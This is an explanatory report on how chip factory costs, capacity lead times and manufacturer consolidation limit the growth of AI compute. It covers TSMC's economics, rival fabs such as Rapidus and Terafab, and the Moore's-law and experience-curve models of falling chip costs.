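# Chip factory economics as a limit on AI compute

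## How chip factories turn capital into AI compute

AI compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models. Nearly all of it comes from AI accelerators, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, which are processors specialised for the large parallel calculations these models need. Accelerators are made in a small number of chip factories, or fabs, which each cost billions of dollars and take years to build. By the end of 2025, the five largest chip designers had shipped about 20 million accelerators, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research group Epoch AI. Forecasts of AI progress often assume that the supply will keep growing several-fold a year. That growth would require continued spending on fabs, starting well before the chips are needed.

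### From blank wafer to data center

Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, is a convenient example. Newer accelerators have overtaken it, but forecasters still count compute in H100-equivalents, and its successors are made in much the same way.

Nvidia designs the H100 but owns no fab. The design work takes a year or longer, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the policy institute IAPS. Engineers design for one process node, a generation of manufacturing technology with a nominal size such as 5 nm or 3 nm, using the fab's kit of design rules. A finished design is therefore hard to move to another manufacturer. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips to other firms' designs, manufactures the H100. Google, Amazon and AMD also use TSMC, and Epoch AI estimates that it does about 90% of the world's fabrication at advanced nodes.

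Specialist suppliers make wafers by growing very pure silicon in furnaces, slicing it into discs 300 mm across and polishing them. TSMC coats each wafer with a light-sensitive chemical and projects a pattern onto it through a photomask, which works like a stencil. It develops the coating to open gaps in it, then etches away the material under the gaps, implants other substances to change how the silicon conducts, polishes the surface and begins the next layer. After hundreds of steps, the wafer holds trillions of transistors and the metal wiring that connects them.

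The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines. To produce the light, an EUV machine hits 50,000 droplets of tin a second, two or three times each, and heats them to far above the temperature of the sun. The wafer and mask move back and forth at 60 miles an hour and have to stop within nanometers of the right place. ASML took more than 30 years to turn the concept into a commercially useful machine, according to the University of Illinois' *Computer creation and supply chains*. MacroPolo reports that each machine costs more than $150 million and takes 18 months to build.

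Next the wafer is cut into rectangular dies and tested. Some dies will be defective, and the share that work is the yield. If a wafer has room for 60 large dies and 48 of them work, the yield is 80%. Raising it to 90% would give six more chips from the same wafer, with no new machines. ASE of Taiwan, Amkor of the United States and JCET of China do much of the chip industry's packaging and testing, but an H100 needs a more demanding kind of packaging, which TSMC does itself.

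The processor is of little use without fast memory beside it. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by stacking memory chips and connecting them vertically, then ship the stacks to TSMC. In a process called CoWoS, TSMC mounts the processor and six stacks side by side on a connecting layer. The package then goes onto a circuit board, the board into a server, and the server into a rack in a cloud or AI company's data center. A current accelerator draws around 1,000 watts at full load. Based on figures in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee is the world's largest AI data center.

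Making an accelerator is quick compared with building the factory. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC fabricates the processor die roughly 16 weeks before the finished accelerator ships and packages it roughly 8 weeks before. An order placed with a fab that has spare capacity can therefore become compute within months. If the fab is full, the wait depends on how fast someone can build another one.

### Why a fab is mostly fixed cost

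A fab's owner pays for the building and the machines before selling any wafers. On TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (January 2026), for example, chief executive C.C. Wei said that construction of the company's second fab in Arizona was complete. Under an accelerated schedule, the machines would be installed during 2026 and volume production would begin in the second half of 2027.

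Accountants spread the purchase price of the machines over the years they are in use, and call the yearly charge depreciation. In TSMC's *2025Q4 Consolidated Financial Statements*, depreciation is NT$638 billion of the NT$1,528 billion total production cost for 2025, or about 42%. Pay and benefits for production staff add another 15%, and a company can't cut those quickly either without losing people it took years to train. Depreciation's share is probably higher at a new fab, because the 42% average includes older factories whose machines TSMC has already written off. The figure also comes from a year of strong demand, when the charge was spread over a great many wafers.

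Suppose a hypothetical fab costs $30 billion, its owner writes that off over five years, and it can process 50,000 wafers a month. Depreciation is then $6 billion a year. If materials and power add $4,000 a wafer, running at half capacity instead of full capacity cuts the annual cost by only a seventh, from $8.4 billion to $7.2 billion. If wafers sell for $20,000 each, the owner makes $3.6 billion a year at full capacity, loses $1.2 billion at half capacity, and breaks even at about 63% of capacity.

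A new node lowers TSMC's profitability at first because the machines are expensive and there are few wafers to spread their cost over. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes a fall in gross margin to growing shipments of 2 nm chips, in a quarter of record profit. The 3 nm node entered volume production in late 2022, but on TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), finance chief Wendell Huang said he expected its margin to reach the company average only in the second half of 2026. Huang added that margins are "generally very high" once the machines are fully depreciated.

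A fab owner has more reason to fear building too much than building too little. Spare capacity means years of depreciation without revenue to offset it, while a shortage mostly means lost sales, and a manufacturer with few rivals may still keep the customer. Buyers can make the owner more willing to build by taking on some of the risk. At the end of 2025, TSMC held about NT$190 billion (roughly $6 billion) that customers had paid to reserve capacity. That is a substantial sum, but far less than TSMC's capital expenditure that year, which was $40.9 billion.

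### Counting compute

Most compute forecasts start from an identity:

new compute per year = spending on accelerators × price-performance

Price-performance is the computing power that a dollar buys. Epoch AI finds that it has doubled roughly every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or grown about 1.3 times a year. If spending doubles in a year and price-performance improves by a factor of 1.3, buyers get 2 × 1.3 = 2.6 times as much new compute. Recent growth has been similar, with the computing power of accelerators sold each quarter growing about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's sales data.

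The table applies the same growth rates over three years, starting from an assumed $100 billion of spending, a price of $25,000 per H100-equivalent and 4 million H100-equivalents already installed.

| Year | Spending | Price per H100-equivalent | New compute (H100-equivalents) | Installed stock at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 billion | $25,000 | 4.0 million | 8.0 million |
| 2 | $200 billion | $19,200 | 10.4 million | 18.4 million |
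| 3 | $400 billion | $14,800 | 27.0 million | 45.4 million |

New compute and the installed stock are easy to confuse, and they respond differently to trouble at the fabs. If sales in year 3 only matched those of year 2, growth in new compute would drop from 2.6 times to nothing. The stock would still rise from 18.4 to 28.8 million, or 1.6 times. A stalled chip industry would go on adding to the world's compute for years, at a slowing rate. (The table ignores chips that fail or retire. For frontier training they age fast: Epoch AI puts the median time between a leading chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it at 3.9 years.)

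A single training run uses only part of the world's stock of AI chips. IAPS gives an estimate of 10,000 Nvidia V100s for OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, and a reported 25,000 A100s for GPT-4 in 2023. In 2024 Nvidia shipped an estimated 1.5 to 2 million of the newer H100s, at least sixty times the number of chips used for GPT-4. The rest of the stock serves users, runs experiments or belongs to other organizations. A developer can therefore temporarily grow its largest run faster than the world's supply of chips by using a larger share of the stock or training for longer. IAPS cites an Epoch AI analysis that attributes about 40% of past growth in training compute to larger numbers of chips, 27% to better chips and 33% to longer training. Both methods have limits, since no run can use more than the whole stock and nobody wants to wait many years for a model.

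The identity holds by definition, so it can't be used on its own to predict what happens when buyers spend more, and the two factors on its right-hand side are not independent. Suppose buyers double their spending to $200 billion in year 2, but the fabs can deliver only 6 million H100-equivalents. The price then settles at about $33,000 each. Price-performance falls to three quarters of its old level, and new compute grows 1.5 times instead of 2.6 times. A forecaster who multiplies a spending trend by a price trend is assuming that there will be enough factory capacity to make the chips.

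### Physical, economic and capacity limits

Three kinds of limit could stop them from being there. Physical limits are set by nature, and the standard example is the smallest transistor that works. Fabrication is already close to the scale of individual atoms, so shrinking can't continue forever, though it hasn't stopped. On the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei described a node due in volume production in 2028 that packs close to 20% more onto the same area than the 2 nm node. An end to shrinking would cap what fits on a chip rather than total compute, because the industry could still make more chips.

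Chip production reaches an economic limit when investors will not or cannot pay for capacity that engineers could build. On the January 2026 call, an analyst asked Wei about fears of an AI bubble. Wei admitted to being "very nervous" and said that investing $52 to $56 billion that year without care would be "a big disaster to TSMC for sure". Wei had spent three or four months asking customers, and the cloud companies that buy from them, about their returns from AI, and had checked their finances. The answers satisfied Wei, and the investment went ahead. Had they not, the world would have had fewer accelerators at the end of the decade for financial rather than technical reasons. Rising fab costs increase the amount of money at stake in each such decision.

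A capacity limit is the most the industry can make in a given year with the fabs, machines and trained people already in place or on order. New spending takes time to raise that limit. Wei said TSMC's $52 to $56 billion budget would contribute "almost none" to output in 2026 and a little in 2027, and that the money was really for supply in 2028 and 2029. TSMC raised the budget to between $60 and $64 billion in July, and the same delay applies to the extra money.

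Money can ease a capacity limit, but only after a lead time. According to Wei, a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output. Developing a new node, building the capacity for it and ramping it up takes five to seven years. In the meantime, TSMC can convert 5 nm machines to 3 nm work and get more wafers from existing lines, and the 2026 shortages have led it to do both. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*, major customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix and the EUV machines for those lines. But EUV machines also take time to build, and a new memory line yields no extra accelerators unless processor and packaging capacity grow too.

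The lead time also makes capacity an economic problem, because a factory's owner has to commit to building it before knowing what demand will be. If spending on accelerators doubles every year, it grows eightfold in three years, so a firm that breaks ground today has to build for a market eight times the present size to meet that demand. In January, TSMC forecast that its revenue from AI accelerators would grow by a percentage in the mid to high 50s each year from 2024 to 2029, which is a little under fourfold in three years. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since TSMC receives only part of what buyers pay for an accelerator, but the gap suggests that TSMC, whose factories matter most, has been planning for slower growth than a yearly doubling of spending.

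Whether fabs limit AI training before physics does thus depends partly on the time frame. Over the next few years, it depends on whether fab capacity already built or on order can supply the new compute that forecasts assume, and on how much of the total stock of compute developers will put into a single run. After that, it depends on whether investors will commit to enough new fabs, at rising cost and several years ahead of demand. Physical limits will set the pace only if enough compute is available for training runs in both periods.

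## Records of factory cost and the shrinking number of manufacturers

A new leading-edge chip factory cost about $1.5 billion in the late 1990s and costs almost $30 billion today. Over roughly the same period, the number of companies building them has fallen from about twenty to three. If costs keep climbing, the remaining manufacturers could also stop building them, and AI compute would then reach an economic limit well before a physical one.

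### What a new fab costs

The longest run of figures comes from *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay that the independent writer Gwern Branwen published in 2012 and has updated since. It puts the cost of a fab at about $1.5 billion in 1998, $2 billion in 2004, $3 billion in 2007 and $5 billion in 2010. These nominal figures double about every seven years. The essay also converts them into present-day dollars, which gives $3.3 billion for 1998 and $7.9 billion for 2010, a doubling roughly every ten years.

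Only scattered estimates exist for the years since 2010. In the table below, the 2002 figure comes from Kiel University's *Costs of Chip Production*, the 2023 figure from Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Semiconductors*, and the 2020 and 2026 figures from Bajarin's *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* (2026), an analyst's study of manufacturing costs. The other figures come from Gwern's essay. All figures are nominal.

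| Date | Cost | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | $1.5 billion | A new fab |
| 2002 | $2 billion | Intel's New Mexico fab at opening |
| 2007 | $3 billion | Intel's Fab 32, later revised to $3.5 billion |
| 2010 | $5 billion | A new fab |
| 2012 | Over $9.3 billion | TSMC's Fab 15 in Taiwan |
| 2017 | $10–12 billion | A 7 nm fab, estimate by GlobalFoundries' chief executive |
| 2017 | $14–18 billion | A future 5 nm fab, same estimate |
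| 2020 | $16 billion | 50,000 wafers a month at 5 nm |
| 2023 | Up to $20 billion | A new fab plus development of its process |
| 2026 | $28–30 billion | 50,000 wafers a month at 2 nm or the node after it |
| 2028 | Over $32 billion | TSMC's planned "1 nm" node |

The rows don't all cover the same costs. Stanford's $20 billion includes the research needed to develop a manufacturing process, which can add a lot. Kiel estimated that developing a new generation of memory chips and building the factory for it cost about $7 billion around 2003, soon after Intel had opened a fab for $2 billion. Opening costs also exclude later upgrades, such as the roughly $4.5 billion Intel spent on the New Mexico fab between 2007 and 2010.

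Most of the figures also come without a capacity, so a fab that costs twice as much may just be twice as big. Bajarin's two estimates are the most useful because both are for a capacity of 50,000 wafers a month, which cost about $16 billion at 5 nm and $28 to $30 billion at 2 nm. TSMC began volume production at 5 nm in 2020 and at 2 nm in late 2025, so the cost has been doubling about every six years. Both estimates come from one analyst's proprietary model, but other figures are similar. *Running Faster*, a chapter of an online history of the industry, gives the cost of a fab as $2 billion at 130 nm in 2002 and $28 billion at 2 nm in 2025, which is also a doubling about every six years. The consultancy Simon-Kucher estimates that a single advanced fab costs only $15 to $20 billion, which could be consistent with the other figures if that fab is smaller.

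Recorded fab costs have risen more slowly than Rock's law predicts. The law is named after Arthur Rock, an early investor in Intel and for many years its chairman. The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore* states it as a doubling of the cost of a fab every four years, though the investor Steve Jurvetson, writing in 2004, put it at three. Starting from $1.5 billion in 1998, a four-year doubling gives $12 billion in 2010 and $192 billion in 2026, while the recorded costs are $5 billion and a little under $30 billion respectively. Arguments that use Rock's law to show that fabs are about to become unaffordable therefore rely on a figure more than six times too high. A seven-year doubling from the same starting point gives about $25 billion for 2026, which is much closer.

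Fab costs that double every six or seven years grow 10 to 12% a year, while the world economy grows at perhaps half that rate in nominal terms. Costs can't outpace the economy forever. For now, though, they are growing more slowly than the revenue of TSMC, the largest buyer of fabs, which is on course to rise 44% in dollar terms in 2026, according to *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026).

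### What the fab adds to the price of a chip

The journalist Philip Ross disputed worries about rising fab costs in *5 Commandments* (2003), which reviewed several of the technology industry's rules of thumb and found that Rock's law had failed. Under that law, a fab should have cost $10 billion by 2003. The market research firm VLSI Research estimated the actual cost at $2 billion, no higher than in the late 1990s, even though machines could now process 40 or 50 wafers an hour, up from 20 in the early 1990s. Costs began rising again soon afterwards, so Ross's evidence that they had levelled off was quickly outdated.

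Ross's second argument, that what matters is the value of a fab's output and not the fab's cost, has held up better. A $100 billion fab would be worth building if it could make transistors cheaply enough to undercut a $10 billion competitor, provided that somebody could raise the money.

As a simplified example, suppose a fab costs $20 billion, its owner writes the cost off over five years, and it processes 50,000 wafers a month. It processes 3 million wafers in that time, so the fab's cost comes to about $6,700 per wafer. If each wafer yields 60 good accelerator chips, that is about $110 per chip. The table shows the result under different assumptions and compares it with $25,000, the price assumed earlier for an H100-equivalent.

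| Fab | Fab cost per wafer | Fab cost per chip | Share of a $25,000 accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion, running full | $6,700 | $110 | 0.4% |
| $40 billion, running full | $13,300 | $220 | 0.9% |
| $20 billion, running half full | $13,300 | $220 | 0.9% |
| $40 billion, running half full | $26,700 | $440 | 1.8% |
| $100 billion, running full | $33,300 | $560 | 2.2% |

Doubling the cost of the fab adds $110 to the unit cost of a product that sells for $25,000. Halving utilisation has the same effect, since the owner spreads the same sum over half as many wafers. But when signing the contracts, the owner knows roughly what the fab will cost but not how full it will be.

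The first row understates the fab's share of an accelerator's price. It assumes a perfect yield, leaves out investors' return and counts only one die per accelerator, while newer accelerators often combine two large dies in one package. An 80% yield would give only 48 good chips a wafer. With that yield, a $30 billion fab, a 10% annual return and two dies per accelerator, the fab's share comes to about $550. That is around 2% of a $25,000 price, and two-die accelerators usually sell for more.

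Actual wafer prices suggest the same order of magnitude. Shilov (2026) reported in *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus to offer lower wafer pricing than TSMC* that the start-up plans to undercut TSMC by charging about $20,000 for a 2 nm wafer. At 60 chips a wafer, that is about $333 a chip, including materials, labour and profit. Memory, packaging and the accelerator designer's large margin are extra.

The obstacle for AI buyers is the up-front sum, not the unit cost of fabrication, which they could afford even if fabs cost five times as much. Someone has to commit at least $20 billion, years before the first sale, and then find customers for 3 million wafers. If the fab in the example made only accelerator dies, it would produce 36 million a year, almost twice as many as the five largest designers had shipped in total by the end of 2025. Lower yields and multi-die packages narrow that gap, but one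 fab is still a very large bet on the market for AI chips, and fab owners have usually needed orders for phone and computer chips to fill the remaining capacity.

In 2003 a more expensive fab did make cheaper transistors, as TechInsights' *Rising Wafer Fab Costs and Moore's 2nd Law* (2003) also found, but that seems to have stopped, which complicates Ross's argument. According to Stanford, the cost per transistor levelled off around 2012. Bajarin estimates that manufacturing a billion transistors on a large AI chip costs about $5.40 at 5 nm and about $11 (from the high single digits to the low teens) at A16, the node after 2 nm. If the direction of these estimates is right, the newest fabs no longer make cheaper transistors than older ones. They pay off only because customers will accept more expensive transistors to get better chips, such as ones that do more computing per watt.

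### From twenty manufacturers to three

About 20 companies manufactured chips at 130 nm when it was the newest node, in the early 2000s. A decade later, only five manufactured at 22/20 nm, according to a 2012 count by Luca Benini that Gwern reproduces. A separate count in the *Financial Times* lists 14 companies at 90 nm and nine at 45 nm. Three companies, TSMC, Samsung and Intel, manufacture at 2 nm, and Rapidus is trying to become the fourth. China's SMIC, which can't buy EUV machines, is a few generations behind. TSMC is so dominant that AI chip designers effectively have fewer than three manufacturers to choose from.

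AMD left chip manufacturing in 2009, when it spun off its factories as GlobalFoundries with backing from Abu Dhabi. It had completed a fab in Dresden in 2000, partly with borrowed money. Atiq Raza, a senior executive who left AMD in 1999, had wanted to wait a year and pay for the fab out of profits, and later said that AMD never recovered from the way it had financed the project. GlobalFoundries had revenue of $3.5 billion in 2010 and began a fab in New York whose first stage alone cost more than $4.6 billion. The state reportedly contributed about $1 billion.

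By 2017, GlobalFoundries' chief executive, Sanjay Jha, was estimating that a 7 nm fab would cost $10 to $12 billion and a 5 nm fab $14 to $18 billion. The company's sales were around $6 billion a year, so staying at the leading edge would have meant spending almost two years of revenue on one fab and, two or three years later, nearly three years of revenue on the next. In August 2018, under a new chief executive, GlobalFoundries stopped work on 7 nm. It has made chips at older nodes ever since, and AMD moved its most advanced processors to TSMC.

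Around 2009, Intel argued that a company needed about $9 billion in annual revenue to afford to keep building new fabs, which left five companies in the world. That threshold was a little under twice the cost of a fab at the time. The same ratio applied to a $28 to $30 billion fab gives a threshold of just over $50 billion. Intel's 2025 revenue was about $53 billion, so by this crude calculation it only just qualifies.

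High cost leads to such concentration only because a small manufacturer can't make chips as cheaply as a large one. Its chips cost more partly because developing a process costs about the same no matter how many wafers a company sells. If development takes $6 billion, a manufacturer that sells 3 million wafers can recover the money by adding $2,000 to the price of each, while one that sells 500,000 has to add $12,000. The industry spent around $30 billion on research and development in 2009, which was 17% of its revenue and 40% more than ten years before.

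Large fabs can also keep their machines busier. A production line needs many kinds of machine, which work at different speeds, and an EUV machine costs its owner the same whether it is busy or idle. The owner of a large fab can buy the right number of each kind to keep nearly all of them working, while the owner of a small fab must buy at least one of each, even if some may often sit idle. Engineers in a large fab also see more wafers and find the causes of defects sooner, which is one source of the experience curve.

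Customers add to the leader's advantage. A 2012 estimate put the cost of designing a complex 14 nm chip at $200 to $500 million, plus $20 to $50 million each time the designers had to correct and remake it. A company that has spent that much doesn't want to risk it on a manufacturer with uncertain yields. It also can't spend that much on a product that sells in small numbers, so each new node attracts fewer products than the last and needs fewer fabs. The remaining customers are large, and most of them choose the manufacturer that already has high volume.

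### The predicted end of fab building

Rising costs might in time drive out the remaining manufacturers too. Evertiq's *Is Moore's Law becoming academic?* (2009) reported a June 2009 forecast by Len Jelinek, chief manufacturing analyst at the research firm iSuppli, that from 2014 it would no longer pay to keep shrinking transistors in volume production. Engineers could still make them smaller, but manufacturing tools for nodes below about 20 nm would cost more than they could ever earn back. Part of Jelinek's evidence was that revenue from 65 nm chips was falling more slowly after its peak than revenue from 90 nm chips had. Customers were staying longer with old nodes, so the owner of a new fab would have to wait longer for them to move.

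*The Economic Limit to Moore's Law* (Rupp and Selberherr, 2010) presents a simple model of the same idea. It assumes that the cost of a fab grows at its historical rate until it reaches a fixed share of gross world product. After that, the cost can grow only as fast as the world economy, and the number of transistors on a chip also grows more slowly. The slowdown begins around 2015 if the share is 0.01%, and around 2025 if it is 0.03%.

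World output was about $75 trillion in 2015, so the lower cap of 0.01% was worth $7.5 billion. TSMC's Fab 15 had already passed that amount in 2012, and fab costs kept rising. World output is now roughly $120 trillion, which makes the higher cap of 0.03% worth about $36 billion. A $28 to $30 billion fab is close to 0.025% of world output, so fab costs haven't yet reached the higher cap. If they keep rising about 10% a year and the world economy grows 5% a year in nominal terms, the cost of a fab will pass 0.03% of world output around 2030 and 0.1% in the mid-2050s.

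There is little reason to expect building to stop at 0.03%, however. Rupp and Selberherr didn't derive the figure from what investors can raise or what customers will pay. TSMC alone has budgeted about 0.05% of world output for capital spending in 2026. Rupp and Selberherr also pointed out that several parties funding large fabs jointly could delay the economic limit for many years, perhaps long enough for chips to reach physical limits first.

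Chip designers and governments in effect share the cost of leading-edge fabs. A contract manufacturer collects orders from many designers, none of which could fill such a fab alone, and some of them now pay in advance. The US CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $52.7 billion for chip manufacturing, research and training, along with a 25% tax credit on manufacturing investment. Consolidation also helped the survivors, because each company that left the leading edge released customers to those that stayed. The three remaining companies can therefore afford 2 nm fabs, which the nine that split the market at 45 nm could not all have done.

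iSuppli's forecast was right about more than its failure suggests. Transistors did stop getting much cheaper within a few years of the date Jelinek gave, and most manufacturers did give up on new nodes. Its mistake was about demand. Smartphones brought in hundreds of millions of buyers a year for advanced chips, and after them came AI companies for which the manufacturing cost of a chip hardly matters. Bajarin thinks that costs like today's might in another era have forced "a much broader pause at the leading edge", and that AI is the first market large and urgent enough to absorb them.

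If Bajarin is right, fab building now depends on AI spending as much as AI depends on fabs, so a forecaster can't assume that the next generation of factories will be built without that spending. If AI companies cut their orders sharply, manufacturers would face the conditions that iSuppli described in 2009, but with fabs that cost about six times as much as they did then.

Gordon Moore raised a broader version of the problem in 1995. The Chip Letter quotes his calculation that the chip industry had been about 0.1% of world output in 1986 and, at the same growth rate, would reach 1% by 2005 and 10% by 2025. He said that much over 1% would be a surprise. The Chip Letter estimates that the industry's share was about a quarter of 1% in 2023. Growth had slowed, as Moore expected, but the industry could still grow a good deal before becoming implausibly large.

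### Could smaller fabs fill the gap?

A common view is that manufacturers would build smaller, cheaper fabs if investors one day refused to pay for a $60 or $100 billion one. The standard objection is that fabs are already close to the size that gives the most output per dollar, so a half-size fab costs well over half as much. Some of the equipment also can't be scaled down. An EUV machine with a much weaker laser would produce no usable light, so nobody can build a half-power version at half the price.

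This objection is weaker than it looks for AI chips, because AI companies can afford the inefficiency of small fabs. If a fab with half the capacity of the $20 billion one costs $13 billion, or 65% as much, the cost per wafer rises from $6,700 to about $8,700, and the cost per chip from $110 to $145. A maker of cheap phone chips couldn't absorb a 30% increase, but an extra $35 would hardly matter to the buyer of a $25,000 accelerator.

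A smaller fab doesn't reduce the cost of developing the process or the years it takes to get good yields. Manufacturers could avoid both by building more fabs for an old process that already works. On Bajarin's figures, capacity for 50,000 wafers a month costs little more than half as much at 5 nm as at 2 nm, and each transistor costs about half as much to make. The chips would use more electricity for the same work, which matters to anyone short of power for a data center. But if shrinking transistors further became too expensive, manufacturers would copy existing factories, and the cost of each chip would level off. The growth of compute would slow but not stop, as it would if shrinking reached a physical limit.

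### Four challengers to TSMC

Four companies are trying to overcome this barrier at the end of 2026, and they lack different things. What happens to companies that try is the best test of how high the barrier has become.

Samsung is the best equipped of TSMC's rivals. It funds its fabs from a large memory business, has its own 2 nm process and also makes HBM, but it is a distant second in contract manufacturing. There are signs that customers are looking for an alternative to TSMC. In October 2026, HardverFokusz.hu's *Az Intel és Elon Musk közös Terafabot épít* (2026), a Hungarian report on Musk's plans, appeared beside a headline about Anthropic and a 2 nm chip from Samsung. A headline is weak evidence of order volume, but AI companies have an obvious motive to support a second supplier when TSMC has no spare capacity.

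Intel has the factories and a competitive process, but too few outside customers to share the cost. In its quarterly report of July 2025, the company warned that it might pause or abandon its next node, 14A, if it couldn't find a significant outside customer. More than a year later, chief executive Lip-Bu Tan confirmed that Intel will license 14A to Terafab, the chip complex that Elon Musk's companies are planning in Texas. A licence would bring Intel some income without requiring it to pay for the fab. But it would bring in less than selling the wafers, and it wouldn't add any production at Intel's own factories.

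Rapidus, a new chipmaker, was founded in 2022 with backing from the Japanese government but no factories or customers. A state agency's investment in June 2026 brought its funding to ¥425 billion, about $2.7 billion, according to Evertiq's *Rapidus Corporation completes $943 million funding round* (2026). This share capital, which doesn't include research subsidies, is less than a tenth of the cost of building capacity for 50,000 wafers a month at 2 nm. By July the company had EUV lithography running at its one fab, in Hokkaido, and had made a prototype 2 nm transistor. It also had 60 potential customers, but none had committed to buying in volume, according to James's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (2026).

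Rapidus's problems since then have been technical. After making a working transistor, manufacturers usually make SRAM, the fast memory inside a processor, because it consists of millions of identical tiny cells and quickly exposes any flaw in the process. Rapidus is reportedly struggling to make working SRAM, and *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (Shilov, 2026) describes this as a threat to the company's plan for mass production in 2027. On December 3, Nikkei Asia reported that Rapidus would delay full-scale production of high-end AI chips to fiscal 2028 or later. *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028* (Faisal, 2026) reports the company's explanation that customers are asking for more and the design kit for data center chips is harder to finish. Simpler chips for cars and robots should still enter production between October 2027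 and March 2028. The newest entrant will therefore supply no AI accelerators in quantity before 2028, and probably few for some time after that.

Musk's Terafab has a customer and plenty of money but no manufacturing process. It is meant to secure chips for Tesla, SpaceX and xAI, according to Yu (2026), in *Inside Terafab*, so it should not have Rapidus's difficulty finding buyers. Reported investment figures vary with the date and scope. In June, Zafar (2026), in *Musk's Terafab Scores 18 Year Intel Veteran As Foundry Manager*, called it a $55 billion project. In August, Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape* gave an initial investment of $16.8 billion and 100 million square feet of manufacturing space. Alex (2026), in *Tesla and SpaceX Terafab*, a less authoritative article, mentions a possible expansion to $119 billion, with test chips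 in 2027 and a further target in 2028.

At Bajarin's prices, $16.8 billion would buy capacity for about 29,000 wafers a month at 2 nm, and $119 billion would buy about 205,000. Terafab would get less capacity than this for either sum, because Musk also wants to make memory and to package and test the chips on the same site. The floor area of 100 million square feet is harder to believe. It would be 250 times the clean-room area of Intel's New Mexico fab (400,000 square feet), and the initial budget could equip only a small part of it.

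Terafab lacks experience, so it has turned to companies that have it. Musk's team will build and run the plant using Intel's process, under Gary Jiang, a manager who spent 18 years at Intel. HardverFokusz.hu reports that Terafab has begun ordering machines from ASML and other toolmakers and is negotiating with TSMC. TSMC would not license its technology, but it might help build and maintain the plant in exchange for renting some of the capacity. Chen, citing people in the supply chain, says TSMC is increasingly open about the bargaining power its lead gives it.

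If the arrangement holds, Terafab would add a new owner of fabs but not a new source of manufacturing technology. Money on Musk's scale can apparently buy a site and a place in the queue for machines, but the knowledge of how to make 2 nm chips still has to come from one of the three companies that have it. Money also does not remove the lead time. Even at the pace of TSMC, which has built many fabs, a plant begun in 2026 would reach capacity between 2029 and 2031.

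## Records of falling chip prices and what explains them

The cost of a leading-edge fab rose almost twentyfold after 1998, but computing power became far cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300, an accelerator that began shipping in 2025, does about 37 times as much computing per dollar as the company's P100 from 2016.

For most of the industry's history, each new fab put many more transistors on a wafer than the one before, so chips could get cheaper even as fabs got more expensive. For example, if a new node doubles the number of transistors on a wafer and raises the full cost of making the wafer, including the fab, by 20%, the cost per transistor falls by 40%.

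Whether building more fabs would speed this decline depends on what causes it, and the two standard descriptions of falling costs imply different answers.

### Time or output

Moore's law began as a claim about the cheapest way to make a chip. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then at Fairchild Semiconductor, observed that putting more components on a chip lowered the cost of each one, up to the point where defects spoiled too many chips. The number of components at this cheapest point had been doubling every year. The Chip Letter recounts how Moore extended the line from 50 or 60 components in 1965 to 65,000 in 1975, and then in 1975 lengthened the doubling time to two years. (The popular figure of 18 months comes from Dave House, a colleague at Intel, who was talking about computer performance.)

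Researchers who compare technologies use a looser version, in which the cost of a unit falls by the same percentage every year:

C(t) = C(0) × e^(−mt)

Here t is the time in years and m is the rate of decline. The formula doesn't include the amount produced, so taken literally, it implies that costs would keep falling at the same rate even if the industry shut its factories for two years.

The experience curve, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, relates cost to cumulative output instead:

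C(x) = C(1) × x^(−b)

Here x is the number of units made so far, C(1) is the cost of the first unit, and b determines how steeply the cost falls. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). A learning rate of 20% means that each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, so b is about 0.32. A tenfold increase in cumulative output then multiplies the cost by 10^(−0.32), a cut of about 52%. Under this model, costs would not fall while an industry's factories were shut.

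### A test on 62 technologies

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested both formulas and several others on 62 technologies, including transistors, computer memory, aluminium and beer. For each technology, they had at least ten consecutive years of data on inflation-adjusted unit costs and output. They fitted each formula to the data up to some past year, forecast the later years, and measured the errors. They repeated this from other starting years.

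Wright's formula gave the best forecasts, and Moore's was only slightly worse, mostly at long horizons. A formula based on annual output, which would capture economies of scale alone, did worse than both at short horizons. Nagy and colleagues took this as a sign that producers also learn from experience. But the choice of formula made little difference, because the errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. Even a good formula's forecasts are quite uncertain. Using Moore's formula, the researchers forecast that electricity from household solar panels would cost 2 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

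The near tie has an explanation that D. Sahal pointed out in 1979. If cumulative output doubles every two years and cost falls 20% with each doubling, cost also falls 20% every two years, and no one can tell from a record of costs whether time or output was responsible. If cumulative output grows at a constant rate g, Moore's formula becomes Wright's, with b = m/g. Output had grown roughly exponentially for almost every technology Nagy and colleagues studied, and when they calculated m/g for each one, it closely matched the b they had fitted directly.

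Researchers can tell the two laws apart only by studying technologies whose output growth changes sharply, and the database had too few of them. A later paper, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress* (2017), showed that the two laws' forecast errors have exactly the same variance when cumulative output grows at a constant rate. If Wright's law is true, it forecasts better when that growth fluctuates a lot. Such cases are rare because cumulative output tends to grow smoothly even when annual output doesn't.

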